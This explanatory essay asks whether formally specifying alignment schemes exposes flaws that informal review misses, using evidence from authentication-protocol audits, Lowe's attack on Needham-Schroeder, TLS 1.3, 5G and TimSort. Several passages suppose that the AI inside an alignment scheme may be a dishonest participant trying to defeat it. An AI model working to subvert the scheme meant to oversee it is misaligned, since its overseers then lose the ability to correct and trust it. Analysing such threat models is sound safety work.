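# Does formally specifying an alignment scheme reveal failures that informal review misses?

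## What formal specification is, and what would count as evidence

An alignment scheme is a proposed procedure for making an AI system do what people intend. In debate, for example, two AIs argue before a weaker judge, while other schemes give an AI an objective under which it should accept shutdown. Researchers judge most of these proposals by informal review, in which experts read, discuss, referee or inspect a design and no machine checks the reasoning. A formal specification describes a design and its intended properties in a language with exact meaning, so that a proof or a program can check whether the design has those properties. *It Takes a Village* (Basin, Foster and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how engineers specify network protocols, gives nearly the same definition and contrasts it with the prose, diagrams and pseudocode that network engineers usually call a "specification".

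Most evidence on the value of formal specification comes from outside AI, from security protocols, cloud services, library code and mathematics. How far it applies to alignment depends partly on what one tries to formalize. The question here is about schemes, which are sets of rules or objectives, and whether the rules achieve what their designers promise. Verifying a trained network is a different task, because it means proving something about the outputs of a vast array of numbers over some range of inputs. A sound scheme can still fail if training produces a network that behaves differently from what the scheme assumes, and checking the rules alone would not reveal this.

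### The model, the properties and the threat model

A specification of a design that must withstand an adversary has three parts. The model of the design describes who can do what, and in which order. The properties are exact statements of what the design must always or never do. The threat model defines what an adversary, or a misaligned AI, can see and do.

Mödersheim (2018), in *Protocol Security Verification Tutorial*, writes out all three for a toy example. Alice and Bob want to talk privately but share no key, so Alice asks a server for one. The server creates a new key and sends it to her, and she passes it on to Bob. Those three messages are the model. The main property is that the key stays secret among Alice, Bob and the server. The intruder can read every message on the network and insert messages under a false name. "The protocol is secure" is now a mathematical statement, and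 it is false because nobody encrypts anything. Mödersheim's checking tool finds a two-message attack in which the intruder sends the server a pair of names and the server replies with a key for that pair, without Alice having to do anything.

Even "the key stays secret" is inexact until it lists who is allowed to know the key, because the intruder may also take part under his own name, and is then entitled to the key for that conversation. Mödersheim counts an attack only if the intruder learns a key meant for two honest parties.

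The usual threat model for cryptographic protocols is named after Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao. Paulson (2022), in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I*, describes its intruder as almost omnipotent. He can copy, reroute, delete and create messages, and he may be a registered user of the system, but he cannot guess random values or crack encryption. Analysts call this combination of unbreakable encryption and a hostile network the symbolic model. The threat model also limits which properties are worth stating. Paulson points out that nobody can prove a protocol finishes, because an intruder who can delete messages can always prevent it from finishing. For an alignment scheme, the important case is an intruder who is also a registered user, since the AI taking part in the scheme may be trying to defeat it.

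Engineers who worry more about accidents than attacks use the same structure, with failures in place of the intruder. *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2014), a paper from the cloud company, lists network errors, disk errors, crashes and human operators' actions as events that a design must survive. It sorts properties into safety (the system has never lost data that it accepted) and liveness (every request eventually gets a response).

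### Two ways of checking

In model checking, a tool automatically searches the states that a modelled design can reach, looking for one that violates a property. If it finds one, it returns a counterexample, which is a concrete sequence of steps that ends in the violation. The AWS engineers write their designs in a language called TLA+, and the model checker then tries every combination and ordering of the events they list.

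Such a search normally has a bound. Mödersheim's tool examines one run of the protocol, then two runs side by side, and so on until it finds an attack or the user interrupts it. On a secure protocol, it never stops on its own. A search that finds no attack therefore rules out only attacks within the bound.

A proof can cover every case, however many there are. A proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle, is software that checks every step of a proof written in the software's own language. People still have to supply the right statement to prove. According to Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, the software checks the long argument, and a person checks that the short formal statement expresses the theorem they had in mind. Miranda adds that getting this check wrong is worse than having no proof.

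Miranda's warning concerns a specification gap, which is a difference between what someone formally stated and what they meant, or between what they stated and what the real system does. Neither model checking nor proof can close this gap, because both work only on the specification. A specification may omit a property. When the AWS team checked a data structure inside a lock manager, they missed a liveness bug because they had not checked liveness. A specification may also contradict itself, for instance by setting a number to both 0 and 1, and a contradiction makes it possible to prove any property. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009) warns that the tools it considers do not check for such contradictions.

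The hardest gap to close is between the model and the real system. In *Understanding the Usability of Cryptographic Verification Tools*, Islam, Islam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 16 experienced users of protocol verifiers about what most limited their confidence that their models were faithful. Eight named the lack of any systematic way to validate a model against the real protocol. The sample is small (about 100 people were invited), but most participants were researchers with years of practice, and beginners are unlikely to find the problem easier.

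### Three moments at which a flaw can surface

Formal work can expose a flaw while someone is writing the specification, when a tool returns a counterexample, or when an attempted proof fails. If alignment researchers find most flaws while writing the specification, they could get much of the benefit from careful definitions, without special software.

Writing a formal specification can itself reveal errors. In *Formal Modeling in a Commercial Setting*, Wong and Chechik modelled part of a voice-messaging system at the telecommunications company Nortel, starting from 80 pages of prose requirements. They reported 56 errors in the requirements, and describe some that a series of manual inspections had missed. Most of the errors came from vagueness and missing information. For a component that checked callers' passwords, the prose set no maximum length and didn't say which path a call should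 take if an administrator had set two identical passwords. Anyone who draws the component as a diagram of states and transitions has to decide both. The missing maximum was serious because a caller could crash the system with an abnormally long password, a problem that Nortel's testers had missed while working from the same prose.

Wong and Chechik were not trying to verify anything, and they remark that a language without fully defined formal semantics would have served their purpose. They spent about as much time puzzling over the prose and questioning the engineers as they did on modelling. Basin and colleagues report that, in an analysis of the 5G phone standard, understanding the documents took several person-months, while writing the model took relatively little time. It is therefore hard to tell how much the modelling itself contributed, since a persistent reader with a good list of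 questions might have found some of the same gaps without a model.

One form of evidence is a counterexample that informal review missed. At AWS, Tim Rath designed the mechanism that keeps copies of customers' data consistent in the DynamoDB database. He tested it heavily and wrote detailed informal proofs, which uncovered several early bugs. A model checker then found a sequence of failures and recoveries that could lose data, and the shortest version had 35 steps. A reader of the design seems unlikely to have worked through those steps in the right order.

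Counterexamples need checking too, since a carelessly written model can produce attacks that are impossible in reality. Of the 12 Tamarin verifier users surveyed by Islam and colleagues, 10 said they handled such false alarms by working through the trace by hand, and 8 by correcting the model.

*By a failed proof.* de Gouw, de Boer and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying OpenJDK's Sort Method for Generic Collections*, set out to prove that TimSort, a sorting method in the standard Java library, works correctly. TimSort divides a list into stretches that are already in order, keeps a record of their lengths, and merges stretches as it goes. Its designers intended the recorded lengths to obey a rule at all times: each length exceeds the next one, and also exceeds the sum of the next two. The code tried to maintain the rule by checking only the last three lengths. Suppose the record reads

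120, 80, 25, 20, 30

where 30 has just arrived. Since 25 is less than 20 + 30, the rule fails, and the code merges 25 and 20:

120, 80, 45, 30.

The code now stops, because 80 exceeds 45 + 30 and 45 exceeds 30. But 120 does not exceed 80 + 45, so the rule fails one place further back than the code checks.

Java reserved space for the record on the assumption that the rule always holds. With a suitable input of about 67 million elements, the record outgrows that space and the program crashes. When someone reported an earlier crash of the same kind, the maintainers enlarged one of the limits and marked the bug as fixed. According to de Gouw and de Boer, the researchers found the underlying fault when they failed to prove the code correct and closer analysis showed that the code was broken.

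A failed proof is seldom such clear evidence of a design flaw, because the prover may lack an intermediate step or the model may be too coarse. Islam and colleagues asked users what they do when a proof fails without producing an attack. The three most common answers, each given by 11 of the 16 users, were to simplify the model, add helper lemmas and re-examine the modelling decisions. De Gouw and colleagues could attribute their difficulty with a proof to TimSort itself only after they built an input that crashed the real program.

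### What good evidence would need

A flaw counts against informal review only if experts had accepted the design before the flaw was found. Mödersheim's toy protocol doesn't meet this condition, since no expert would have approved it. TimSort, which dates from 2002, clearly does, because Python, Java and Android were all using it by the time its flaw was found.

The useful measure is the yield, meaning the share of already accepted designs in which formal work finds a flaw, so one needs to know how many designs people examined as well as how many flaws they found. Before TimSort, de Gouw and colleagues had verified Java versions of two simpler sorting methods. Later, in *Proving JDK's Dual Pivot Quicksort Correct*, Beckert, Schiffl and colleagues applied the same tool to the other sorting method in the standard Java library. They proved the code correct, though they found that a condition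 its programmers had described in the source as always true could be false. It is striking that one of the library's two sorting methods could crash, but two methods are too few to estimate the yield. De Gouw and colleagues had also picked TimSort partly for its complexity, and it already had a history of bugs.

Publication bias also distorts the yield. An analysis that breaks a famous protocol makes a better paper than one that finds nothing, so it is more likely to be published. Suppose researchers examine 100 accepted designs and find flaws in 10. If all 10 of those analyses are published, but only 10 of the 90 clean ones are, half the published analyses report flaws, even though the researchers found flaws in only a tenth of the designs. Basin and colleagues present their cases as success stories and note that a tool's developers have often carried out its successful analyses themselves.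 Some bias runs the other way, since a company that catches a flaw before release has little reason to announce it. Nobody knows the net effect, but yields from published cases are probably too high.

Counts of flaws mean little without knowing how severe the flaws are. The Nortel total of 56 includes both the password omission that let a caller crash the system and a failure to say whether callers could interrupt a voice prompt. The TimSort crash was real, but only an enormous, specially built input triggered it.

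The hardest thing to establish is that additional informal review would also have missed the flaw, because reviewers overlook many errors they are capable of seeing. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes an experiment in which a medical journal invited 607 reviewers to read papers containing nine planted major errors. They found 2.6 on average, a miss rate of about 71%. If every error were equally easy to spot and reviewers missed them independently, five reviewers together would miss only 18% (0.71 to the fifth power). Real errors don't meet these conditions, and some may be nearly invisible to everyone. Finding those errors would support the use of formal methods, whereas a flaw that three referees happened to overlook might only be a reason to add a fourth.

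Planted faults make it possible to measure how many faults a review misses, because the experimenter knows the total. Schneider, Tsai and Martin (1992), in *An experimental study of fault detection in user requirements documents*, gave nine independent teams the same requirements document with a known number of faults in it. The total is rarely known in formal analyses of real designs, so the evidence is weaker, such as how long a design stood under expert scrutiny or how intricate the counterexample is. Sometimes the evidence includes testimony. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015) reports that the DynamoDB bug had passed through extensive reviews and tests, and that Rath is convinced more of them would not have found it. Rath knew the design better than anyone, but had also chosen the tool, which may have biased this judgment.

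The available evidence meets these demands unevenly. Case reports like the TimSort paper describe a flaw in detail but seldom include how many other designs were checked and found to have none. Audits of a whole family of designs supply that count. Field reports describe what engineers working to deadlines gained from formal specification, though the people reporting usually favour it. Direct comparisons with inspection are the closest to experiments. In mathematics, proof assistants have let researchers recheck arguments that referees had already accepted. Designs that failed after being proved correct count against the method. Formalized alignment schemes are the most direct evidence, but there are far fewer of them than formalized protocols, and most have never been used in practice.

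## Authentication protocols that experts had accepted

An authentication protocol is a short exchange of messages that two computers use to confirm each other's identity. Experts accepted one such protocol for 17 years before anyone published a way to impersonate its users. Informal review should work well on these protocols, because many have only three or four messages and a competent reader can keep the whole design in mind.

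### The Needham-Schroeder public-key protocol

Needham and Schroeder (1978), in *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers*, proposed several protocols for networks with no central machine in charge. They assumed that an intruder could place a computer on every communication path and so alter, copy, replay or forge messages. They conceded that this might seem extreme, but thought any weaker assumption unsafe.

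Their public-key protocol gives each user two keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with Bob's public key, but only Bob has the secret key that decrypts it. The protocol also uses nonces, which are random numbers that a user creates for a single run. The full version has seven messages, four of which fetch public keys from a server. Once Alice and Bob have each other's keys, three messages remain:

1. Alice sends Bob a new nonce, Na, together with her name, encrypted with Bob's public key.
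2. Bob sends Alice both Na and a new nonce of his own, Nb, encrypted with Alice's public key.
3. Alice sends Nb back to Bob, encrypted with Bob's public key.

Only Bob could have decrypted Na, so when Alice gets it back, she concludes that Bob is answering her. Bob likewise concludes from the return of Nb that he is talking to Alice. Needham and Schroeder also suggested that Alice and Bob could number their later messages starting from one of the nonces, since an intruder who didn't know that nonce could not number a forgery correctly.

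Bob's reasoning has a gap. Alice must have decrypted Nb, but she may have sent it to someone else, who passed it on to Bob. She returns Nb to whoever she thinks created it, and she can be wrong about who that was because Bob's message doesn't contain his name.

### Lowe's attack

Lowe (1995), in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, exploited that gap. His intruder controls the network and is also an ordinary user with his own keys, so Alice may have good reason to contact him. When she does, he takes part in two runs of the protocol at once, one with Alice as himself and one with Bob under Alice's name.

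| Step | Alice's run with the intruder | The intruder's run with Bob, posing as Alice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice sends Na and her name, encrypted for the intruder | |
| 2 | | The intruder sends Na and Alice's name, encrypted for Bob |
| 3 | | Bob replies with Na and Nb, encrypted for Alice |
| 4 | The intruder forwards Bob's reply to Alice, unopened | |
| 5 | Alice returns Nb, encrypted for the intruder | |
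| 6 | | The intruder sends Nb, encrypted for Bob |

The intruder cannot read Bob's reply, but it contains Alice's nonce and a new one, which is what Alice expects in a reply from the intruder. He forwards it to her, and she decrypts it for him. Bob now believes that Alice has opened a session with him, and the intruder knows both nonces, so he can forge any later message that relies on them as proof of identity. In Lowe's example, Bob is a bank, and the intruder instructs it in Alice's name to transfer £1,000 to his account.

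The repair puts one more field, Bob's name, inside the encrypted reply with Na and Nb. When the intruder forwards the reply, Alice finds Bob's name instead of the intruder's and stops. Lowe notes that this follows a rule of thumb that Martín Abadi and Needham himself had written down a year earlier, which advises designers to mention a name explicitly if a message's meaning depends on it.

Lowe credits Dorothy Denning and Giovanni Sacco with pointing out in 1981 that the seven-message version of the protocol does not guarantee that the public keys are current, so an intruder could replay an old public key whose matching private key he had obtained. Informal review therefore found this weakness within three years of the protocol's publication but missed the impersonation attack for another fourteen.

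### How Lowe modelled the intruder

In *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* (1996), Lowe analysed the protocol with the model checker FDR. FDR takes a description of a system and a description of its permitted behaviour, both written in CSP, a notation for processes that interact by exchanging messages. It then tests whether every sequence of events the system can produce is permitted.

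Lowe wrote Alice and Bob as processes that follow the protocol. The intruder's process records the nonces he knows and the encrypted messages he cannot decrypt. At each point it allows every move that this information makes possible, rather than following a set strategy, and FDR tries all of these moves.

What the intruder can know follows from five rules, which are the symbolic model in exact form. From the messages he has seen, the intruder can produce:

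- any of those messages again;
- two messages joined together, if he can produce each of them;
- either part of a joined message;
- a message encrypted with a key, if he can produce both the message and the key;
- the contents of an encrypted message, if he can produce the key that decrypts it.

He can do nothing else. An encrypted message is a sealed box that he can store and forward but not shake, weigh or pick.

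Lowe also needed an exact statement of authentication. He added events that record what each party believes is happening, such as "Alice has started a run with Bob" and "Bob has committed to a session with Alice". To protect Bob, he required that Bob commit to a session with Alice only after she has started a matching run with him. The same property with the roles reversed protects Alice.

FDR confirmed the property that protects Alice and refuted the one that protects Bob. Its counterexample has eight events: a user asks Alice to contact the intruder, Alice starts that run, and the six messages in the table above follow. Bob can then commit to a session that Alice never started. Lowe reports that such checks typically took less than two minutes.

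The result depends on which property is checked. Alice is active throughout the attack and decrypts Bob's nonce, so the protocol would have passed if Lowe had required only that Alice be present on the network when Bob finishes.

### From a small system to any size

FDR found no attack on the repaired protocol, but it had searched only a system in which Alice could start one run and Bob could answer one. An attack might need more runs or more users. Cremers, Lafourcade and Nadeau point out in *Comparing State Spaces in Automatic Security Protocol Analysis* that protocol security is undecidable, so no program can decide for every protocol whether it is secure. The amount of computation also grows quickly as the system gets larger. For a protocol with two roles, two honest users and one intruder, their formula gives 12 possible ways for a user to take part in a run. That makes 78 combinations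 of two and 1,365 combinations of four, before discarding those that differ only by swapping the honest users' names.

Lowe covered systems of any size with a proof by hand. Suppose the intruder impersonates Alice to Bob. Bob has sent out Na, Nb and his own name, encrypted for Alice, and the intruder has to return Nb but cannot decrypt the message. Lowe proves that his only option is to pass the message to an honest user as the second message of another run, and to learn Nb from that user's reply. That user must be Alice, because the message is encrypted for her, and she accepts it only if she is running the protocol with Bob, because it contains his name. Alice therefore did start a run with Bob, so the intruder has not impersonated her.

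Lowe uses a similar argument to show that any attack in which an intruder impersonates Bob to Alice would need only two runs, so it would fit inside the small system that FDR had already searched. He then shows that several intruders working together can do no more than one intruder can alone.

He states that the proof does not cover systems that use certain ways of encrypting long messages, such as cipher block chaining. These methods can allow an intruder to cut one encrypted message into separately encrypted pieces, and the five rules do not include that move.

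### What the tool contributed

The publications leave some uncertainty about how Lowe found the attack, which people often cite as a flaw that a machine found and experts missed. His three-page 1995 paper explains the attack in full but never mentions FDR. In his 1996 paper, he writes that he used FDR to discover the attack and cites the 1995 paper as an earlier report of it. He probably found the attack with FDR before presenting it in the 1995 paper, but neither paper gives the order of events. Cremers and colleagues credit the discovery to FDR together with Casper, a program that translates simple protocol descriptions into input for FDR, although the University of Oxford's *Security Publications by Gavin Lowe* dates the first Casper paper to 1997.

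Lowe's attack is short enough to follow by hand, whereas the failure that a model checker found in Amazon's DynamoDB took 35 steps. Much of the work was in specifying that the intruder may also be a user whom Alice chooses to contact, because a three-message protocol then leaves few possibilities to check. A patient analyst with the same threat model could have found the attack without software.

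The tool's contribution to the repair is easier to establish. In 1995 Lowe only conjectured that the repaired protocol was safe, and wrote that proving it was a topic of current research. A year later he proved it safe within the symbolic model. FDR did the tedious checking of cases, and an argument by hand covered systems of all other sizes.

### An earlier proof of the same protocol

Seven years before the FDR paper, Burrows, Abadi and Needham (1989) had analysed the protocol in *A Logic of Authentication*, using a formal logic now known as BAN after their initials. Needham was checking his own design.

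BAN logic tracks what each participant is entitled to believe. If Alice believes that only she and Bob have a key, and she sees a message encrypted with it, one rule lets her believe that Bob once sent the contents. If she also knows that the contents are fresh, another rule lets her believe that Bob still stands by them. To analyse a protocol, one rewrites each message as a logical statement of what it conveys (a step called idealizing), lists the initial assumptions and applies the rules. For the Needham-Schroeder protocol, the derivation concludes that Bob believes that Alice believes that Na is a secret between the two of them. In Lowe's attack, Bob's belief is false because Alice thinks she shares Na with the intruder.

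The 1989 proof by Burrows and colleagues allowed for hostile outsiders on the network but deliberately excluded untrustworthy participants. In Lowe's attack, the intruder is such a participant. Alice chooses him as her partner, and he misuses the nonce she gives him. Lowe calls the proof incorrect, while Cremers and colleagues say it missed the flaw because it made different assumptions about the intruder. The second description seems fairer, but either way, a reader who remembered only that the protocol had a proof would have been misled. Leaving out dishonest participants would matter even more for an alignment scheme, in which the AI may be one.

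The rewriting step also caused trouble. Bob's real reply contains two nonces and no names, but its idealized version states that Nb is a secret shared by *Alice and Bob*. The formal version therefore already contained the name that Lowe's repair later added to the message. Burrows and colleagues justified such additions by arguing that the sender would not have sent the message without holding the belief. Bob does hold it, but Alice cannot tell from the real message that the belief is Bob's. This is a specification gap, because formalizing the design quietly repaired it.

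The same paper describes an attack very close to Lowe's on a different protocol. A draft of X.509, an international standard for signed communication, suggested that in its three-message version Bob need not check the timestamp on Alice's opening message. Burrows and colleagues found that without this check they could not derive that Alice had sent the message recently, and they worked out how an intruder could exploit this. The intruder replays an old opening message from Alice to Bob, and Bob answers with a nonce. The intruder then gets Alice to open a session with him and offers her Bob's nonce as his own, which she signs. He passes her signature to Bob, who takes it as proof that the old message is new. Burrows and colleagues suggested fixing this by putting Bob's name in the last message.

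In 1989 one of the original designers of Needham-Schroeder and coauthors published an attack on X.509 with the same structure as Lowe's, involving a participant who cheats, and a repair of the same kind. They had looked for the reason when their proof for X.509 failed, but their proof for Needham-Schroeder had succeeded, which presumably gave them less reason to look. They marked four of the eight protocols they studied as having bugs, at least two of which Denning and Sacco had already reported.

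### Seventeen protocols in ISO/IEC 9798

The Needham-Schroeder protocol is famous because it broke, so estimating the yield takes an audit of a whole family.

ISO/IEC 9798 is an international standard for authentication. Other standards rely on it, including guidelines for European banks. In *Provably Repairing the ISO/IEC 9798 Standard for Entity Authentication*, Basin, Cremers and Meier (2012) checked the 17 protocols in its first four parts at the request of CRYPTREC, a committee that evaluates cryptography for the Japanese government. Researchers had already found weaknesses in earlier versions, and ISO had revised the standard several times, most recently in 2010.

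The standard contained no threat model and did not define the properties its protocols should have. Its introduction referred to one-way and mutual authentication and listed some relevant attacks, such as replaying a message or reflecting it back to its sender, but did not claim that any protocol resisted them. Reviewers therefore had no exact criteria to check a protocol against, and the auditors had to supply the threat model and the definitions themselves.

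They used the symbolic model as their threat model and tested properties of different strength. Aliveness, the weakest, requires only that if Bob finishes a run apparently with Alice, then Alice has been active. Agreement also requires that the two had the same view of the data they exchanged and of who was playing which role. Their tool, Scyther, searches for attacks involving any number of runs, so they did not need a separate argument like Lowe's to extend their results beyond a small system.

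One attack, which they call a role mix-up, works on a protocol of just two messages. Alice and Bob share a secret key. The initiator sends a timestamp and a check value, which she computes with the key from the timestamp and the responder's name. The responder sends back a timestamp of his own and a check value computed from that timestamp and the initiator's name. Both messages thus consist of a time and the recipient's name, and nothing marks one as an opening and the other as a reply. The attack uses this likeness:

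1. Alice opens a session with Bob.
2. Bob replies, as the responder.
3. The adversary intercepts the reply and delivers it to Alice as the opening message of a new session.
4. Alice answers it, as the responder, and concludes that Bob has started a session with her.

Bob has not started an exchange. The adversary has only delivered a message to the wrong place, without breaking any encryption. The consequences depend on the application, because the standard doesn't specify how to use the optional text fields in each message. Alice reads text that Bob wrote for a reply as if it belonged to an opening message. If an application put orders in opening messages and receipts in replies, she might act on a receipt as though it were an order.

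Two protocols that rely on a trusted server fail more badly. The server, Pete, shares a key with each user, and the standard did not forbid him from also acting as an ordinary user. If he does, an adversary can make him both the server and the initiator in the same exchange. The key Pete shares with Alice works the same way in both directions, so as initiator he accepts a message he produced as server and forwards part of it to Bob. Bob finishes the exchange believing that Alice is present, although she took no part in it.

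Basin and colleagues write that they found attacks on five protocols and two protocol variants. Their list of attacks contains six protocols, plus two variants in which users have a separate key for each direction. The counts match if we exclude the one protocol whose only listed attack requires a computer to misread a user's name as a random number. They therefore found attacks on 5 or 6 of the 17 protocols, about 29% or 35%.

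Basin and colleagues describe the weaknesses as a mixture of old and new, without counting each kind, but a good deal was old. In *Analyzing a Library of Security Protocols using Casper and FDR*, Donovan, Norris and Lowe (1999) had found weaknesses in six protocols from this standard, which Basin and colleagues say resembled the role mix-ups and reflections of 2012. An analysis with another tool had found a role mix-up in one of the protocols based on digital signatures. The attacks on the two server protocols are the clearest new results, since the 1999 survey had reported no attack on either. Neither earlier analysis had proposed repairs, and some of the weaknesses they reported were still in the standard more than a decade later.

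Basin and colleagues judge that most implementations need only weak authentication and would not suffer a security breach from these flaws. Every protocol in the standard guarantees aliveness as long as trusted servers play no other role, but many guarantee nothing stronger. With these protocols, a user who receives an encrypted text field apparently from Bob cannot assume that Bob sent it.

Basin and colleagues proposed small repairs. Every encrypted or signed component should carry a label identifying its protocol and position, unused optional fields should be marked as empty, and trusted servers in two of the protocols should play no other role. They proved the repaired protocols correct, even when all the protocols run side by side with the same keys. Their program generated the proofs in under 20 seconds, and the proof assistant Isabelle checked them in under three hours. The journal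 version, *Provably repairing the ISO/IEC 9798 standard for entity authentication* (2013), reports that ISO released an updated standard based on these findings.

According to Basin and colleagues, Abadi and Needham's rules of thumb for designers would not have prevented most of the weaknesses. Every protocol in the standard already followed their rule about names. The role mix-ups and reflections were possible because messages from different steps have a similar structure, so a recipient can accept one at the wrong point. In the two server protocols, the messages identified everyone involved but not who was playing which role. The auditors proposed that designers also label components, and that they include the names and roles of everyone involved in each encrypted component unless there is a compelling reason not to. Together these two rules would have prevented every weakness the auditors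 found, and the second would also have prevented Lowe's attack. Designers can apply both rules without any software, but it took formal analysis to show that the older rules were too weak.

### Thirty-three mechanisms in ISO/IEC 11770

A companion standard, ISO/IEC 11770, describes ways for two parties to set up a shared key. Unlike the other standard, it lists the security properties its mechanisms are supposed to have, so an audit can count how many of those claims are false. In *Improving the ISO/IEC 11770 standard for key management techniques*, Cremers and Horvat checked all 33 mechanisms in parts 2 and 3 of the standard, using the versions current in June 2014. They found 17 false claims across seven mechanisms.

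| Mechanisms | False claims | What goes wrong | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-8, 2-9, 2-12, 2-13 | 12 | A trusted server also acts as a user | The implementation lets it do so |
| 2-11 | 1 | A user mistakes a name for key material | The implementation cannot tell them apart |
| 3-KT-6 | 1 | An adversary chains together messages from several runs | Three conditions that most implementations will not meet |
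| 3-KA-11 | 3 | One party never uses a secret of its own | Always |

Twelve of the 17 false claims come from a known problem with trusted servers. The four mechanisms in the first row inherited it from the ISO/IEC 9798 protocols they are based on. ISO had accepted the repair for the original protocols, but nobody had applied it to the derived ones. Cremers and Horvat calculate that the earlier audit's recommendations would have removed every false claim except the three about 3-KA-11.

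Those three errors are the least excusable. The mechanism copies a mode of TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, in which only the server proves its identity. Alice, the other party, uses no secret, so anyone can claim to be her. Yet the standard claimed that both sides could be sure who held the key. It also claimed that past conversations would stay secret even if both parties' long-term keys were stolen, but stealing Bob's alone is enough to expose them. Cremers and Horvat found these errors automatically, like the rest, but remark that manual inspection should have caught them. The formal audit's main advantage in this case was that it checked every mechanism equally thoroughly.

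Trying to write the stated properties formally also exposed problems in the definitions. According to the standard, each party using one mechanism could be sure that the other was the only one with the key, but neither could be sure that the other had it. Cremers and Horvat could not find an exact reading under which both statements could be true. They also found two readings of forward secrecy, the property that stolen long-term keys do not expose past conversations. The weaker reading covers only conversations that the adversary did not tamper with at the time. They adopted it because most of the mechanisms for which the standard claimed mutual forward secrecy satisfied only this reading, and a stricter one would have raised the count of false claims.

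The standard described its properties in prose, but this specification was incomplete because it had no threat model. The auditors had to infer one from the claimed properties. For instance, the standard listed forward secrecy for only some mechanisms, so they reasoned that the adversary must be able to steal long-term keys.

### What the yields allow one to infer

The two ISO audits found violations in 5 or 6 of 17 protocols and in 7 of 33, or between about a fifth and a third. Both covered every protocol in the parts they examined, so the analysts did not pick out the designs that looked weakest. Selection could still have biased the results, because CRYPTREC requested an analysis of a standard that already had a history of attacks, and publication bias can affect audits too.

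The two figures are also not independent, because four mechanisms in the second audit inherited their flaw from ISO/IEC 9798. Excluding those four, that audit found false claims in 3 of the remaining 29 mechanisms, or about a tenth.

Prior scrutiny is also hard to compare across designs. Cremers and Horvat note that researchers have studied ISO's security protocols less than others, possibly because outsiders must buy the final text. Acceptance by an ISO committee is therefore weaker evidence of quality than the academic attention that TLS 1.3, for example, received as a draft. Formal specification should reveal fewer flaws in a design that many outsiders have already tried to break.

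The number of failures found depends above all on which property is checked. None of the 17 protocols in ISO/IEC 9798 fails if the only requirement is aliveness and trusted servers play no other roles. Two fail if servers may play other roles, and requiring agreement as well raises the number to five or six. The committee had never said which of these it wanted, so the audit partly measured the difference between a vague goal and a demanding one.

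The auditors of ISO/IEC 9798 introduced exact properties and automatic search at the same time, so the benefits of the two are difficult to separate. ISO/IEC 11770 helps a little, because its reviewers had a list of properties in prose and still approved 17 false claims. Neither audit tested how well the same reviewers would have done with exact definitions and an explicit threat model but no search tool.

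## Formal analysis of internet, phone and payment standards

The ISO protocols have only a few messages each, but the standards behind phone networks and card payments fill hundreds or thousands of pages. Two of the most used tools for analyzing such standards, Tamarin and ProVerif, work in the symbolic model and set no limit on how many runs of a protocol an adversary can combine. Morio, Ivanov and Künnemann (2026), in *A Sound Translation from Tamarin to ProVerif*, explain that ProVerif is usually faster but may report attacks that cannot happen, whereas Tamarin avoids false attacks but doesn't always finish. They automatically translated 121 Tamarin models for ProVerif, and in their main comparison the tools gave the same answer to 237 of the 238 questions on which both reached a result. Errors in the tools are therefore probably rare, but errors in the models are a bigger worry because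 both tools would reproduce them.

### TLS 1.3 and Signal's PQXDH

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, released many drafts of TLS 1.3 before finishing it in 2018. In 2016 Cas Cremers and three colleagues modelled the tenth draft in Tamarin and proved its main security properties. They then added to the model a feature planned for a later draft that would let a server ask a client to prove its identity after a connection had begun. In this extended model, Tamarin found a way for an attacker to impersonate the client.

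Suppose Alice connects to a dishonest server, which separately connects to Bob. Both connections later resume from saved secrets, and the server copies the random numbers from each connection into the other. When Bob asks for proof of identity, the server passes his request to Alice, who signs a record of her own connection. That record is identical to the one for the server's connection to Bob, so her signature convinces Bob that he is talking to her. Lowe's attack on Needham-Schroeder has the same structure.

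The IETF working group confirmed the problem, and in the finished standard the client signs a fuller record that differs between the two connections. Nobody had to update deployed software, because the feature was still only a proposal.

In 2023 the messaging service Signal published PQXDH, a key-exchange protocol meant to stop anyone who records messages today from decrypting them with a future quantum computer. Karthikeyan Bhargavan and colleagues, one of whom worked at Signal, analysed it with ProVerif and with CryptoVerif, a tool that makes more realistic mathematical assumptions instead of treating encryption as unbreakable. They found two gaps in the specification. It did not require PQXDH's two kinds of public key to be distinguishable, so an attacker might have passed one off as the other. It also allowed any post-quantum encryption method that met a standard security definition,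 but that definition doesn't guarantee that two users agree on which key they used.

Neither gap affected Signal's own app, because the app encodes the two kinds of key differently and its encryption method, Kyber, ties the shared secret to the key. Another developer working only from the specification could have made choices that left an app vulnerable. Signal revised the specification, and the team proved security properties of the revised protocol.

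### 5G authentication

When a phone joins a 5G network, a protocol called 5G AKA authenticates the phone, the home network that bills the subscriber, and the serving network that runs the nearby antenna. The two networks often belong to different companies when the subscriber is abroad. 3GPP, the group that standardizes mobile networks, specified the protocol and published the final version of its first 5G release in June 2018. In *A Formal Analysis of 5G Authentication*, Basin, Radomirović and colleagues (2018) extracted the protocol and its goals from 722 pages in four documents and modelled it in about 500 lines of Tamarin code.

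Formal analysis of a phone standard showed that a subscriber could end up paying for someone else's calls. The home network sends the serving network the material for a session key, then sends the subscriber's permanent identity in a later message. If the two networks are running two sessions at once, nothing in the standard ties the identity to the right key. The serving network may then share a key with one phone but record another subscriber's identity for that phone.

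The flaw was three months old. In draft 0.7.1, the home network sent the subscriber's identity together with the challenge that the phone has to answer. Draft 0.8.0, from March 2018, moved the identity to the end of the exchange. As far as Basin and colleagues could tell, the change was meant to stop a dishonest serving network from learning who a subscriber was before the subscriber had responded. It helped privacy but weakened authentication, and a reviewer who judged it by its purpose would probably have approved it.

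The home network could repair the protocol by including in its last message the encrypted identity with which the phone opened the session. Alternatively, 3GPP could state that the channel between the two networks must keep sessions apart. Basin and colleagues thought real networks would need such a channel anyway, for reliability. They therefore found a missing assumption that would matter if someone built a network without such a channel. They did not demonstrate the attack on a live network.

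Basin and colleagues made some of their other findings by reading the standard closely enough to formalize it. 3GPP did not require the phone and the serving network to agree on the session key, although setting up that key is a central purpose of the protocol. It also left confirmation of the key to whatever procedure came next, without stating that the phone must wait for it. The researchers showed that the home network could remove the need for this confirmation by including the serving network's name in the check value that accompanies its challenge.

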